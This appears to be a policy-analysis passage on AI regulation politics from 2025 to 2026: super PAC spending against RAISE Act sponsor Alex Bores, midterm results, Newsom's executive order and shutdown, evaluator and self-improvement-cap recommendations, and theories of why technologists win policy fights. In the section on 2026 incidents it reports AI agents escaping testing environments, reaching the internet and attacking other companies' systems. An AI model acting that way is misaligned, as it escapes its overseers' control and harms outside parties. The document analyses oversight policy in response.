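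Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former engineer at the software company Palantir, sponsored the RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran for the Manhattan seat of retiring Representative Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future had opposed the original bill and accepted the rewritten one, but it still set out to defeat Bores.

Think Big reported its first spending against Bores on December 10, 2025, nine days before Governor Hochul signed the act. No public evidence shows that the group was trying to influence the final negotiations, though the timing raises that suspicion. By the end of March, Transformer had recorded 21 payments against Bores, totaling about $2.4 million. The total eventually passed $8 million, so most of the spending came in the last twelve weeks of the campaign.

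Leading the Future called Bores's views extreme and said Anthropic and its investors were buying him a seat, according to Newsday (2026). Other candidates repeated the accusation about Anthropic. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Estimates of spending for Bores differ mainly because they count different groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's share at roughly $13 million and Stan at about $15 million. Rogelberg's $19 million figure covers all super PACs that favored AI safety. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million of his own money.

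Bores's main opponent, fellow assemblyman Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Nadler, Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg endorsed Lasher, and a Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent $10 million to support him. Outside groups therefore spent about as much for Bores as others spent against him and for Lasher combined.

On June 23 Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores lost by about 5,000 votes, according to The Information. In his victory speech Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and he promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. Carson had said before the vote that his side would win either way. Since Lasher's victory didn't mean one fewer vote for AI regulation in Congress, the $8 million that Leading the Future spent made sense only as a warning.

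### Deterrence or backfire

Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators. An ambitious state legislator could see that Bores led on an AI law, faced $8 million in attacks and lost, while Lasher put his name to the same law and avoided such attacks. That legislator might conclude that it is safe to vote for such a bill, and perhaps to co-sponsor it, but not to lead on it.

Other observers thought the attack had backfired. The Information called the result a Pyrrhic victory because the spending had turned a quiet race into national news. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Bores said in his concession speech that "the example set here tonight was very much not the one they intended".

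A March poll gives some support to the claim that the attack ads backfired. According to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, the poll had Bores at 20%, one point ahead of Lasher, after $1.95 million in attack ads. Groups supporting Bores had spent only $602,208 by then, so their ads are unlikely to explain most of his rise. But Public First Action, which supplied the poll, was not neutral, and neither was Calvin. A little-known candidate can also gain support just by campaigning.

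The threat brought in money for the other side. Larsen said he had joined the race because of threats to make examples of candidates. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he started giving because politicians might otherwise feel unable to speak. According to Curi's figures, AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million during the election cycle.

Independent polls taken before and after each burst of advertising could show whether the attacks hurt Bores. To learn whether they scared anyone else, a researcher would have to compare legislators who hope to run for Congress with similar colleagues who don't, before and after August 2025. If the threat worked, the ambitious legislators would have started sponsoring fewer or weaker AI safety bills. If it backfired, sponsors would have gained donations and other candidates would have sought out the issue.

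Both accounts could also be true. An attack can make its target more popular and still worry a colleague who can't count on $19 million from the other side.

### The November results

Scott Wiener won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi, an opponent of SB 1047, was leaving. Public First supported Wiener, but as of late June, Bores's race was the only one in which the two networks opposed each other, according to The Information. Manny Rutinel, who had written an AI bill in Colorado, also won. The table lists the main results from Gage's tally.

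| Network | Backed and won | Backed and lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat, Florida 25th) and candidates in safe seats | Darline Graham (Republican, South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Republican, Montana 1st), Laurie Buckhout (Republican, North Carolina 1st) |
| Public First | Scott Wiener (Democrat, California 11th), Manny Rutinel (Democrat, Colorado 8th), Brian Poindexter (Democrat, Ohio 7th), Bob Brooks (Democrat, Pennsylvania 7th), Pete Ricketts (Republican, Nebraska Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz (Republican, Texas 35th), Rhett Marques (Republican, Alabama 2nd), Scott Singer (Republican, Florida 25th), Alex Mealer (Republican, Texas 9th) |

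Every Democrat named in the table won, and every Republican except Ricketts lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so party explains these results at least as well as AI money does. The networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican.

The same caution applies to Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two groups that attacked candidates they saw as friendly to the AI industry. Gage credits them with defeating all 11 of their targets. But that total counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him, and all but one of the targets were Republicans.

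Until then, Leading the Future had mostly avoided risk. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. According to Stan, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million, for Graham, well below what it had spent against Bores in the primary. It finished with more than $20 million unspent. Gage's post-election count, based on FEC filings, shows $27.9 million in spending by super PACs on the industry's side and $44.4 million by those favoring regulation. Citation Needed, White's site, puts Leading the Future's network alone at $37.6 million, although it uses the same filings. On either count, the industry's side lacked the overwhelming spending advantage that a threat like Fairshake's requires.

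After the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that members of Congress would fear the industry's super PACs less. That is plausible, but Leading the Future says it is committed to several election cycles, and a primary in 2028 could again leave a sponsor isolated.

### How much voters cared

A super PAC doesn't need voters to care about AI, because its ads can attack a candidate on any issue. Public concern about AI matters more to the legislator, who has to decide whether voters would reward opposing the industry.

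In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 57% of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but this concern did not necessarily decide their votes. When Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, though it had gained more importance than any other issue. Rogelberg reported both results just after the New York primary.

When NBC's November exit poll asked what had influenced people's votes, 56% rated AI and data centers as either a major factor or a crucial one. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more voters named other factors, including the cost of living and corruption. The poll also combined AI and data centers in one question. Local voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but people who oppose having one nearby mostly cite the environment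 and their quality of life, so few of them can have been voting for safety frameworks.

### Whether legislators held back

Legislators did not generally become more cautious after Leading the Future started in August 2025, which suggests that its threat did not work broadly. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and the Illinois House passed its audit law unanimously nine months after the group started. Carson told CNBC in July that he had seen more AI bills in Congress, though he has an interest in saying so. He attributed the increase partly to concern about new models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

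Some politicians chose to confront the industry in their campaigns. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, had sponsored an AI transparency bill that the White House pressed him to drop. He criticized AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate, won his race in June and said he would keep working on AI. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers.

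This is evidence against the idea that election spending deters legislators from passing AI laws in general, but it doesn't rule out that the spending deters them from proposing the strictest measures. The count of state bills covers every kind of AI law, including rules on chatbots and deepfakes. OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's law, so voting for it carried little risk of attack. Leading the Future objected to Bores's original bill, which would have banned the release of dangerous models and imposed heavier fines. No state has since enacted such a ban. Legislators may have been afraid to propose one, or they may have expected their governor to remove it, as Hochul did. Bill counts can't distinguish between these explanations, because in both cases no bill is introduced.

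## How the incidents of 2026 revived parts of SB 1047

In September 2026, while super PACs were still spending on the midterms, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how California could require some of the measures he had vetoed in SB 1047. AI agents had recently escaped from tests and attacked outside computer systems. These incidents gave Newsom a reason to reopen the subject, but they don't fully explain which proposals he took up.

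### Focusing events and prepared proposals

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or near miss that puts a problem on the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon popularized the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three mostly independent processes: people come to see something as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the public mood or the people in office change. When the three come together, advocates have a short time to get a proposal adopted, which Kingdon called a policy window. A focusing event can help open the window, but Kingdon thought it seldom did so alone and usually confirmed a worry people already had.

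Thomas Birkland gave a stricter definition of a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must cause harm or suggest that worse harm is possible, and the harm must fall on a particular place or group. Officials and the public must also learn of it at about the same time, which makes it hard for an industry to settle the matter quietly.

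An event doesn't supply a proposal. After the San Bernardino attack, the FBI had public support for getting into a locked phone, but nobody had a general design for access that security experts would accept. People who wanted stricter AI rules in 2026 had several proposals ready, and SB 1047 was only one of them:

- In March 2025, the expert group that Newsom had set up after the veto suggested independent third-party evaluation of AI models, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025).
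- In January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, reviewed a proposed ballot measure for a state AI safety commission with power to regulate frontier AI companies.
- In July, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced a bill requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, as Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced.

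### From the incidents to the September order

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments, reached the open internet and carried out cyberattacks on other companies and websites. The incidents only loosely fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because they were a series rather than a single rare event. The governor's office later spoke of dozens of incidents.

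Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the attacks seemed to confirm researchers' fears that AI was improving itself beyond human control. The attacks are better evidence of a loss of control than of self-improvement. An agent's escape from a test shows that its developer failed to contain it, but not that it can build a better version of itself.

The fear of self-improvement came more from people inside the companies. In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill all humans", and former colleagues quickly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the call. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) described commitments from the leaders of Anthropic,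 OpenAI and others.

AI company employees had also warned legislators in 2024, but OpenAI's management opposed SB 1047 at the time. Executives who ask for a slowdown are more persuasive than outside critics because their companies earn money from faster progress. They still have a stake in the outcome, however, since a leading company could gain from a slowdown that also held back its rivals. President Trump called the slowdown proposals a "conspiracy", which made action by Congress look less likely.

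On September 18 Newsom signed his executive order. It gave two state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the law on outside safety evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of safety frameworks, an emergency "kill switch", and wider incident reporting that would cover loss of control. The order also told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405, the two new laws on verification and auditors. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order itself did not require anyone to build a kill switch.

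Five days later, Newsom named four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the U.S. AI Safety Institute (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

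All four welcomed the order and spoke in favor of independent oversight or assessment. Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, had already proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) that governments license private regulators for AI. Newsom could pick respected experts who suited his purpose, as with Fei-Fei Li in 2024, so the new recommendations are weak evidence that AI experts in general had changed their minds.

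### What the state recommended

The Government Operations Agency released its 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. Its proposals are recommendations that will not bind developers unless the legislature passes them in a bill and a governor signs it.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main proposals. The state would set the baseline safety standards that AI companies now write for themselves. Independent organizations would test models during training, development and deployment. Companies would prepare shutdown plans for outsiders to verify, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

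Among the supporters quoted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Thomas Woodside of the advocacy group Secure AI Project wrote that evaluators would work inside the companies and that the state could order a company to correct a problem. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, noted that a company with low revenue would still come under the rules for large developers if it spent heavily on AI research.

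The table compares the proposals with the final text of SB 1047. "Not listed" means the governor's list of main proposals has no equivalent.

| Subject | SB 1047 | November 2026 recommendations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each company wrote its own protocol and had to take reasonable care | The state sets minimum standards | Returned in a stricter form |
| Outside checks | An audit every year | Continuing checks by evaluators inside the company | Returned in a stricter form |
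| Shutdown | Companies must be able to shut down copies they control | Verified shutdown plans, and a state power to order a shutdown | Returned, with a new power |
| Incident reports | Covered some events before anyone was hurt | More kinds of incident than under SB 53 | Returned at least in part |
| Who is covered | Depended on one model's training computation and cost | Research spending can be enough | New |
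| AI that builds its successors | No specific rule | Power to impose a cap | New |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | Not listed | Missing |
| Damages after a catastrophe | The state could sue after a violation | Not listed | Missing |
| Checks on large cloud customers | Required | Not listed | Missing |

The release ban could return indirectly. If the state can set minimum standards, it could require models to meet them before release. Liability would be harder to restore that way, because a safety standard doesn't by itself give the state a right to damages.

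The shutdown power goes well beyond the rule that opponents attacked in 2024. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to ask a court to order a shutdown, but under the new proposal an official could give the order. Neither version can shut down copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

The agency proposed a standby power to cap self-improvement, which the state could use once automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe. Some early reactions overstated this proposal. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, for example, welcomed the report and described it as banning recursive self-improvement. AI Special Session's campaign page, *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety*, quotes the agency as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign wants a cap now because it fears that the state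 will recognize the danger too late.

Newsom's announcement is also hard to reconcile with his 2024 veto message, in which he objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He has now promised baseline standards for "all AI developers", which on their face would cover many more companies than SB 1047 would have. The legislature could resolve this by setting lighter standards for smaller or less risky developers.

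### Whether the incidents caused the change

The governor's office named the incidents and the companies' work on automated AI research as its reasons for the report. This is evidence that they prompted the report, but politicians also choose reasons that sound urgent. *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026), from the small local outlet Focal News, mentioned that many people expected Newsom to run for president in 2028. He repeatedly attacked Trump's approach to AI in his announcements, and a candidate might want that contrast even if there were no new danger.

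The timing suggests that the incidents influenced some proposals more than others. California was already moving back toward verification before the incidents: SB 813 and AB 1405 began as bills in 2025, and the expert group recommended outside evaluation that year. The shutdown power and the wider reporting of lost control correspond much more closely to the incidents.

On the day California published its recommendations, a British House of Commons committee with members from three parties released *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). The committee said that agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The report's chapters cover independent verification, mandatory incident reporting, controls on models used inside companies, and a "power to stop". Britain had no vetoed bill to revive, so the similarity to California's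 recommendations suggests that the incidents favored ideas already common among AI policy specialists, and that California might have arrived at much the same list without SB 1047.

### The bills of December and the next governor

Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so he first considered a special session, in which legislators meet outside the normal calendar and can pass laws that take effect sooner. On November 23 he told the Sacramento Press Club that he was "ready to go" but needed "a partner", meaning the legislature's leaders.

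Newsom still had not called a special session by December 1, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026). He said he would instead sign another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for laws the legislature had not yet passed. He also said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Wolffe thought the next governor was more likely than Newsom to decide whether to hold a special session.

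That governor will be Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former state attorney general. Becerra called the November report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. He said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety", which is similar to an argument Yoshua Bengio made for SB 1047. His statement did not mention the newest proposal, a cap on self-improvement, though he said he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to". He appears more committed to the proposals that resemble SB 1047 than to the cap.

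Bills came when the new legislature met on December 7. Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which The Information's *California Lawmakers to Unveil Pacing Bills; NSA May Restrict Cryptography Research* had expected to be the main bill for slowing AI development. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how it would work:

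1. The bill would apply to the five fastest-moving AI labs.
2. It would limit the share of its computing power that each lab could devote to recursive self-improvement.
3. The labs would produce safety reports every month, and independent organizations would verify them.
4. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter.

Because the limit applies to a share of a lab's computing power, a lab that doubled its computing power could also double the amount it used for self-improvement, unless the state lowered the limit. Officials would also have to decide which work counts as self-improvement, since a model that fixes an error in training software helps to build its successor, but so does any ordinary programming tool.

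The Assure Act would place third-party auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that the day's proposals included safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The moratorium would be stricter than the standby power in the November report.

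The incidents put the subject on the agenda, but each bill still has to get past every veto point that SB 1047 faced.

### Objections and company support

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, had already accused Newsom of abandoning his 2024 principles with an earlier executive order, N-5-26, on what AI companies must attest to if they want state contracts. R Street argued that the order used undefined terms such as "harmful bias", applied them to every AI product regardless of use, and gave rejected companies no appeal. It also complained that Newsom had bypassed the legislature, whereas SB 1047 had gone through hearings and votes.

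The complaint about process does not apply to most of the November recommendations, because they need a statute. The complaint about vague standards could still apply, since nobody can judge a "baseline standard" until officials write it, and a company ordered to shut down a model would want a quick appeal. Newsom's old demand for evidence is easier to meet now, at least on containment, because agents have escaped. The evidence that self-improvement is close to causing a catastrophe is less direct, which may be why the agency did not recommend an immediate cap.

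Trade groups can reuse their objections to SB 53 and the Illinois audit. They now have a stronger reason to object, because evaluators who work inside a company would see more of its secrets than a yearly auditor would.

The companies' position on these bills is less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, including its audits, and their leaders joined the September commitments on slowing down. But supporting a slowdown does not yet mean supporting these bills, because a company can end a voluntary slowdown whenever it likes, while it would have to obey a state cap.

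Bullock noted that the state report lets the legislature decide who selects the verification organizations and who pays them. In Illinois, each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Companies would probably find that arrangement easier to accept, but an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

### Did the veto delay the rules or improve them?

The argument that SB 1047's defeat delayed regulation rests on when its requirements would have started. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models starting in January 2025 and to hire auditors starting in January 2026. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, three years after the shutdown requirement would have started and two years after the audit requirement. A bill passed in a special session could take effect sooner, but still later than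 both dates.

SB 1047 might also have given the state earlier warning, because its reporting rule covered some losses of control before anyone was hurt. SB 53's reporting rule is narrower and might not cover an agent that attacked a website without injuring anyone.

Whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attacks is much less certain. If the escaped agents were still running on their developers' computers, the companies could have switched them off without a law. They needed to contain the agents or notice the escape in time. SB 1047's auditors might have found weak testing environments, but they would have been checking compliance with rules about catastrophic harm and might not have considered a poorly isolated test relevant.

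The opposite view is that the veto gave California time to design better rules. Newsom's expert group drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations to produce *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped SB 53. The newer recommendations also correct weaknesses in SB 1047. They would cover companies based on total research spending, so a company could not avoid the rules by keeping each model's training cost under $100 million. Checks would continue throughout development instead of happening once a year. SB 813 and AB 1405 would help build a supply of qualified evaluators, which hardly existed in 2024.

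These improvements are real on paper, but most did not require the veto. Newsom could have signed SB 1047 and appointed the same experts to suggest amendments. Legislators could then have added a rule on self-improvement after the incidents, as they are trying to do now, and a state agency would have had almost two years of practice overseeing frontier developers.

The best argument for the veto is political, since SB 53 won Anthropic's clear endorsement, met less opposition from organized groups, and gave New York and Illinois a text to copy. If signed, SB 1047 might have faced lawsuits and a stronger campaign for federal preemption. But New York's legislature passed a bill much like SB 1047 in June 2025, even after the veto, so other states might also have copied the stricter law if California had enacted it.

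## Rival explanations of success and what each predicts

Whether California's new AI bills will fare better than SB 1047 depends on why technologists won past fights. They may have had more money, or an advantage from defending existing law. Perhaps few voters followed the issue, or the experts agreed with them. One official may also have made a decision that someone else in the same job would have made differently.

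### Five explanations

The explanation based on money goes back to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members have a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little. People who would be slightly safer under an AI law benefit from it whether or not they campaign for it, so most leave the campaigning to others, while a company facing a $30 million fine has enough at stake to hire a lobbyist. If this difference decides outcomes, AI companies should usually win, even when many more people would gain from a law than lose.

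The best test of that idea is in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues sampled the issues lobbyists were working on instead of choosing famous cases. They drew organizations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had handled. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the rates paid for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

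The side that spent more on lobbying got its way 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions 47%, about what chance would produce. Baumgartner and his co-authors think this is partly because heavy spending by one side mobilizes the other, and partly because rich groups often ally with poor ones. They also warn that existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, and that some issues never come up. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that total spending can cancel out while the positions of a few leading interest groups still influence policy.

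Defending existing policy helped much more than money did. Policy hadn't changed on almost 70% of issues after two years, and on about 60% after four. When it did change, the change was more often large than modest. The sample covers only federal issues, nearly all with some connection to Congress, so the result may not apply as well to California.

A third explanation is that companies win when the public isn't paying attention. Culpepper (2012) writes in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares. American Affairs describes supporting evidence from the political scientist Mark Smith, who examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

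Baumgartner and his co-authors found that attention hardly predicted whether policy changed. That doesn't contradict Culpepper, because attention could affect who wins without making change more or less common.

Engineers would probably prefer to explain success by agreement among independent experts. The nearest source for this explanation in political science is Peter Haas's work in the early 1990s on "epistemic communities", networks of specialists whom officials consult when they are unsure what a policy will do. In one of the 98 issues, a report showed that cutting sulfur in gasoline would reduce harmful emissions more than redesigning engines would. Scientists then agreed so strongly that oil refiners had trouble arguing against new limits. Experts helped to bring in a rule in that case, although they had helped to block rules on encryption and SOPA.

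The last explanation, which follows from Tsebelis's account of veto players, is that the outcome depends on whoever holds the final veto. A governor can still object after legislators redraft a bill. By CalMatters' count, Newsom vetoed six bills in 2025 that he had vetoed before. But an official's wishes are often known only from the decision itself, and in those cases this explanation would fit any outcome. It deserves credit only where the official had taken a position beforehand.

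### How the cases score

In the table, "yes" means that an explanation picks the side that won, "no" means that it picks the loser, and a question mark means that it makes no clear prediction. The rules are:

- Money picks the side that most of the large companies affected took.
- Existing law picks the side that wanted to leave the rules alone.
- Low attention picks the companies if few voters were watching, and their opponents if many were.
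- Expert agreement picks the side that nearly all independent experts took.
- The last official picks whatever the final person who had to approve had already said they wanted.

| Case | Result for the organized technologists | Money | Existing law | Low attention | Expert agreement | Last official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper standard, 1994 | Lost | No | No | ? | No | Yes |
| CALEA, 1994 | Mostly lost | ? | No | ? | ? | Yes |
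| Encryption export limits, eased 1998–2000 | Won | Yes | No | ? | Yes | No |
| SOPA and PIPA, 2012 | Won | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | No |
| Burr-Feinstein draft, 2016 | Won | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | ? |
| EARN IT, 2020–2023 | Won | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | ? |
| Australia's Act, 2018 | Mostly lost | No | No | ? | No | ? |
| Britain's Online Safety Act, 2023 | Mostly lost | No | No | ? | No | ? |
| EU scanning regulation, since 2022 | Mostly won so far | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | ? |
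| SB 1047, 2024 | Won | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| SB 53, 2025 | Law passed after cuts | ? | No | Yes | ? | Yes |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Law passed after cuts | ? | No | Yes | ? | ? |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Lost | No | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Trade group lost | ? | No | ? | ? | ? |

Several of these scores are debatable. Clipper is scored on the Commerce Secretary's approval of the standard. If it were scored on sales of the chip, money and expert agreement would both get a "yes". SOPA gets a question mark for attention because large companies were on both sides, although the film industry's bills advanced quietly and then collapsed once millions noticed them. It gets a "no" for the last official because Harry Reid, who controlled the Senate's schedule, wanted PIPA and still postponed it. SB 1047 gets a question mark in that column, even though one man,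 Newsom, vetoed it, because he only hinted at his view after the legislature had voted.

Predicting that the better-funded side will win is right in four cases and wrong in four, which is about what Baumgartner's sample would suggest. The prediction fails most clearly on the moratorium, where large companies asked Congress for something new and lost 99–1.

The existing-law explanation does worse overall, with six cases right and eight wrong, but its successes are concentrated where a proposal needs many separate agreements. It is right about the EU and four of the five cases in Congress, where the exception is CALEA, which passed as a compromise. It is wrong about seven of the other eight. The cases therefore fit a narrower version, in which opponents defending existing rules have a large advantage when many people must agree to change them, and a much smaller one when a governing majority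 or an executive can act. Tsebelis's theory implies something close to this, but the narrower version comes from these same fourteen cases, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

The selection of cases also biases the comparison against existing law as an explanation. Australia's Act and the three state laws are on the list partly because they passed. The list omits hundreds of forgotten bills that failed, each of which would have added a "yes" for this explanation.

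Expert agreement correctly predicts the outcome in five of the eight cases where it makes a prediction, but existing law is right or wrong in the same cases, except for the export limits. Experts wanted those limits changed and eventually got their way, but companies that stood to lose sales wanted the change too, and they probably mattered more. The experts' effect is easier to see in the text of bills than in whether they passed. SOPA's sponsors, for example, gave up DNS filtering. Expert agreement also wasn't enough to win in Australia, and opponents defeated SB 1047 without it.

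The low-attention explanation gets four cases right and one wrong, the best ratio in the table, but that count rests on rough judgments about what voters noticed. Three of the four cases it gets right are also state AI bills from 2024 and 2025, which had many of the same opponents. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) found that this kind of low-profile advocacy was still common in a noisier political period. Low attention is a plausible explanation of the cuts to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but the cases are too few and too alike to settle the question. The last-official explanation, with three cases right and two wrong, is also unsettled.

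### What one veto can show

SB 1047 is the victory that AI companies and safety advocates cite most, so it matters how much a single veto can prove. According to Capitol Weekly, Newsom acted on 1,206 bills in 2024 and vetoed 189 (15.7%). We can assume for now that a bill like SB 1047 would have faced the same chance of a veto if nobody had campaigned against it.

Suppose strong opposition either makes no difference, leaving the chance of a veto at 15.7%, or raises it to 50%. Someone who considers these hypotheses equally likely before the decision should expect a veto with probability (0.157 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or about 33%. After seeing a veto, they should put the probability that opposition matters at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.157), or 76%.

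That is a real change of opinion, but the estimated effect of opposition changes less. It rises by about nine percentage points, from about 17 (half of 34) before the veto to about 26 (76% of 34) after it.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Every row starts from even odds that opposition matters.

| Chance of a veto without opposition | Chance if opposition matters | Probability that it matters, after the veto | Estimated effect before and after, in percentage points |
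|---|---|---|---|
| 15.7% | 100% | 86% | 42 → 73 |
| 15.7% | 50% | 76% | 17 → 26 |
| 15.7% | 30% | 66% | 7 → 9 |
| 30% | 50% | 63% | 10 → 13 |

The bottom row is probably the most realistic, though nobody has measured the 30%. Organized opposition forms against bills that are new, expensive or unpopular with powerful people, and a governor is more likely to veto such bills even without a campaign. Most of the 1,206 bills that reached Newsom were nothing like SB 1047, so the overall veto rate is a poor estimate of how likely he was to veto it without the campaign.

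The overall veto rate varies widely among California governors. Newsom vetoed fewer than 8% of bills in 2021, by CalMatters' count. *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor's Desk?* (Micheli, 2025) gives an average of 17.4% over 42 years, with a low of just over 1% under Jerry Brown and a high of 35% under Arnold Schwarzenegger. A veto is stronger evidence of the opposition's influence if the governor rarely vetoes bills.

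Newsom's later signing of SB 53 would bring the 76% back down to 65% if that bill had faced equally determined opposition. But it had fewer opponents, and they had already obtained most of the cuts they wanted. Any calculation based on vetoes misses whatever opponents achieve before a bill reaches the governor.

A better estimate would compare SB 1047 with other bills that had similar costs, votes and subjects, some with organized opponents and some without. Somebody could do this using California's committee analyses for all of Newsom's years in office.

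### How alike SOPA and SB 1047 were

The fights over SOPA and SB 1047 differed in nearly every respect that would make a single method work in both. People who cite SB 1047 as a second SOPA nonetheless treat the two victories as repeated successes of one method.

Experts disagreed about SB 1047 in a way that engineers in 2011 did not. Crocker and his colleagues could show that DNS filtering conflicted with DNSSEC, and anyone who understood the protocol could check their reasoning. Kohler and Klaus (2024) observed in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the two sides of the SB 1047 debate generally shared the aims of safety and innovation but differed on how likely and how near the harms were. Nobody could settle that by technical analysis in 2024, so legislators had no technical error to correct.

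The public put far more pressure on Congress over SOPA than on Newsom. The millions who signed petitions or looked up their representatives had chosen to take part, so we can't infer from them what most Americans thought, but politicians could see that the opponents cared. Newsom had two polls with opposite results and no comparable wave of calls from voters.

The potential harm to users was also easier to show with SOPA and PIPA than with SB 1047. On January 18, 2012, anybody who opened Wikipedia could see what a blocked site looked like. The blackout exaggerated what the bills would have done to Wikipedia, but it made a technical dispute easy to understand. If SB 1047 had become law, chatbot users would probably have noticed no change that day. The losses its opponents feared, such as open models never released or startups never founded, are hard to show.

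Finally, SOPA would have put duties on firms such as search engines because of what foreign pirates did, so those firms could fairly call themselves bystanders. SB 1047 put its main duties on the companies that build the AI models. Kohler and Klaus point out that developers already owe the public reasonable care under ordinary injury law, so the bill would mostly have clarified that duty, while giving the state more power to enforce it. Startups and open-source programmers could still claim to be bystanders, which is why opponents relied on them.

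In both cases, though, the opponents only had to prevent a change. This is better evidence that existing law has an advantage than that any particular style of campaign works. An AI law could still provoke a fight like the one over SOPA if it took away something that millions of people use every day.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, released the text of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Their summary of the bill defines an AI system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

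The bill combines four measures:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a ban on systems that show any one of several "precursor" traits
- a pause on advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules
- after the pause, a licensing system in which companies submit plans before development and need approval before public release

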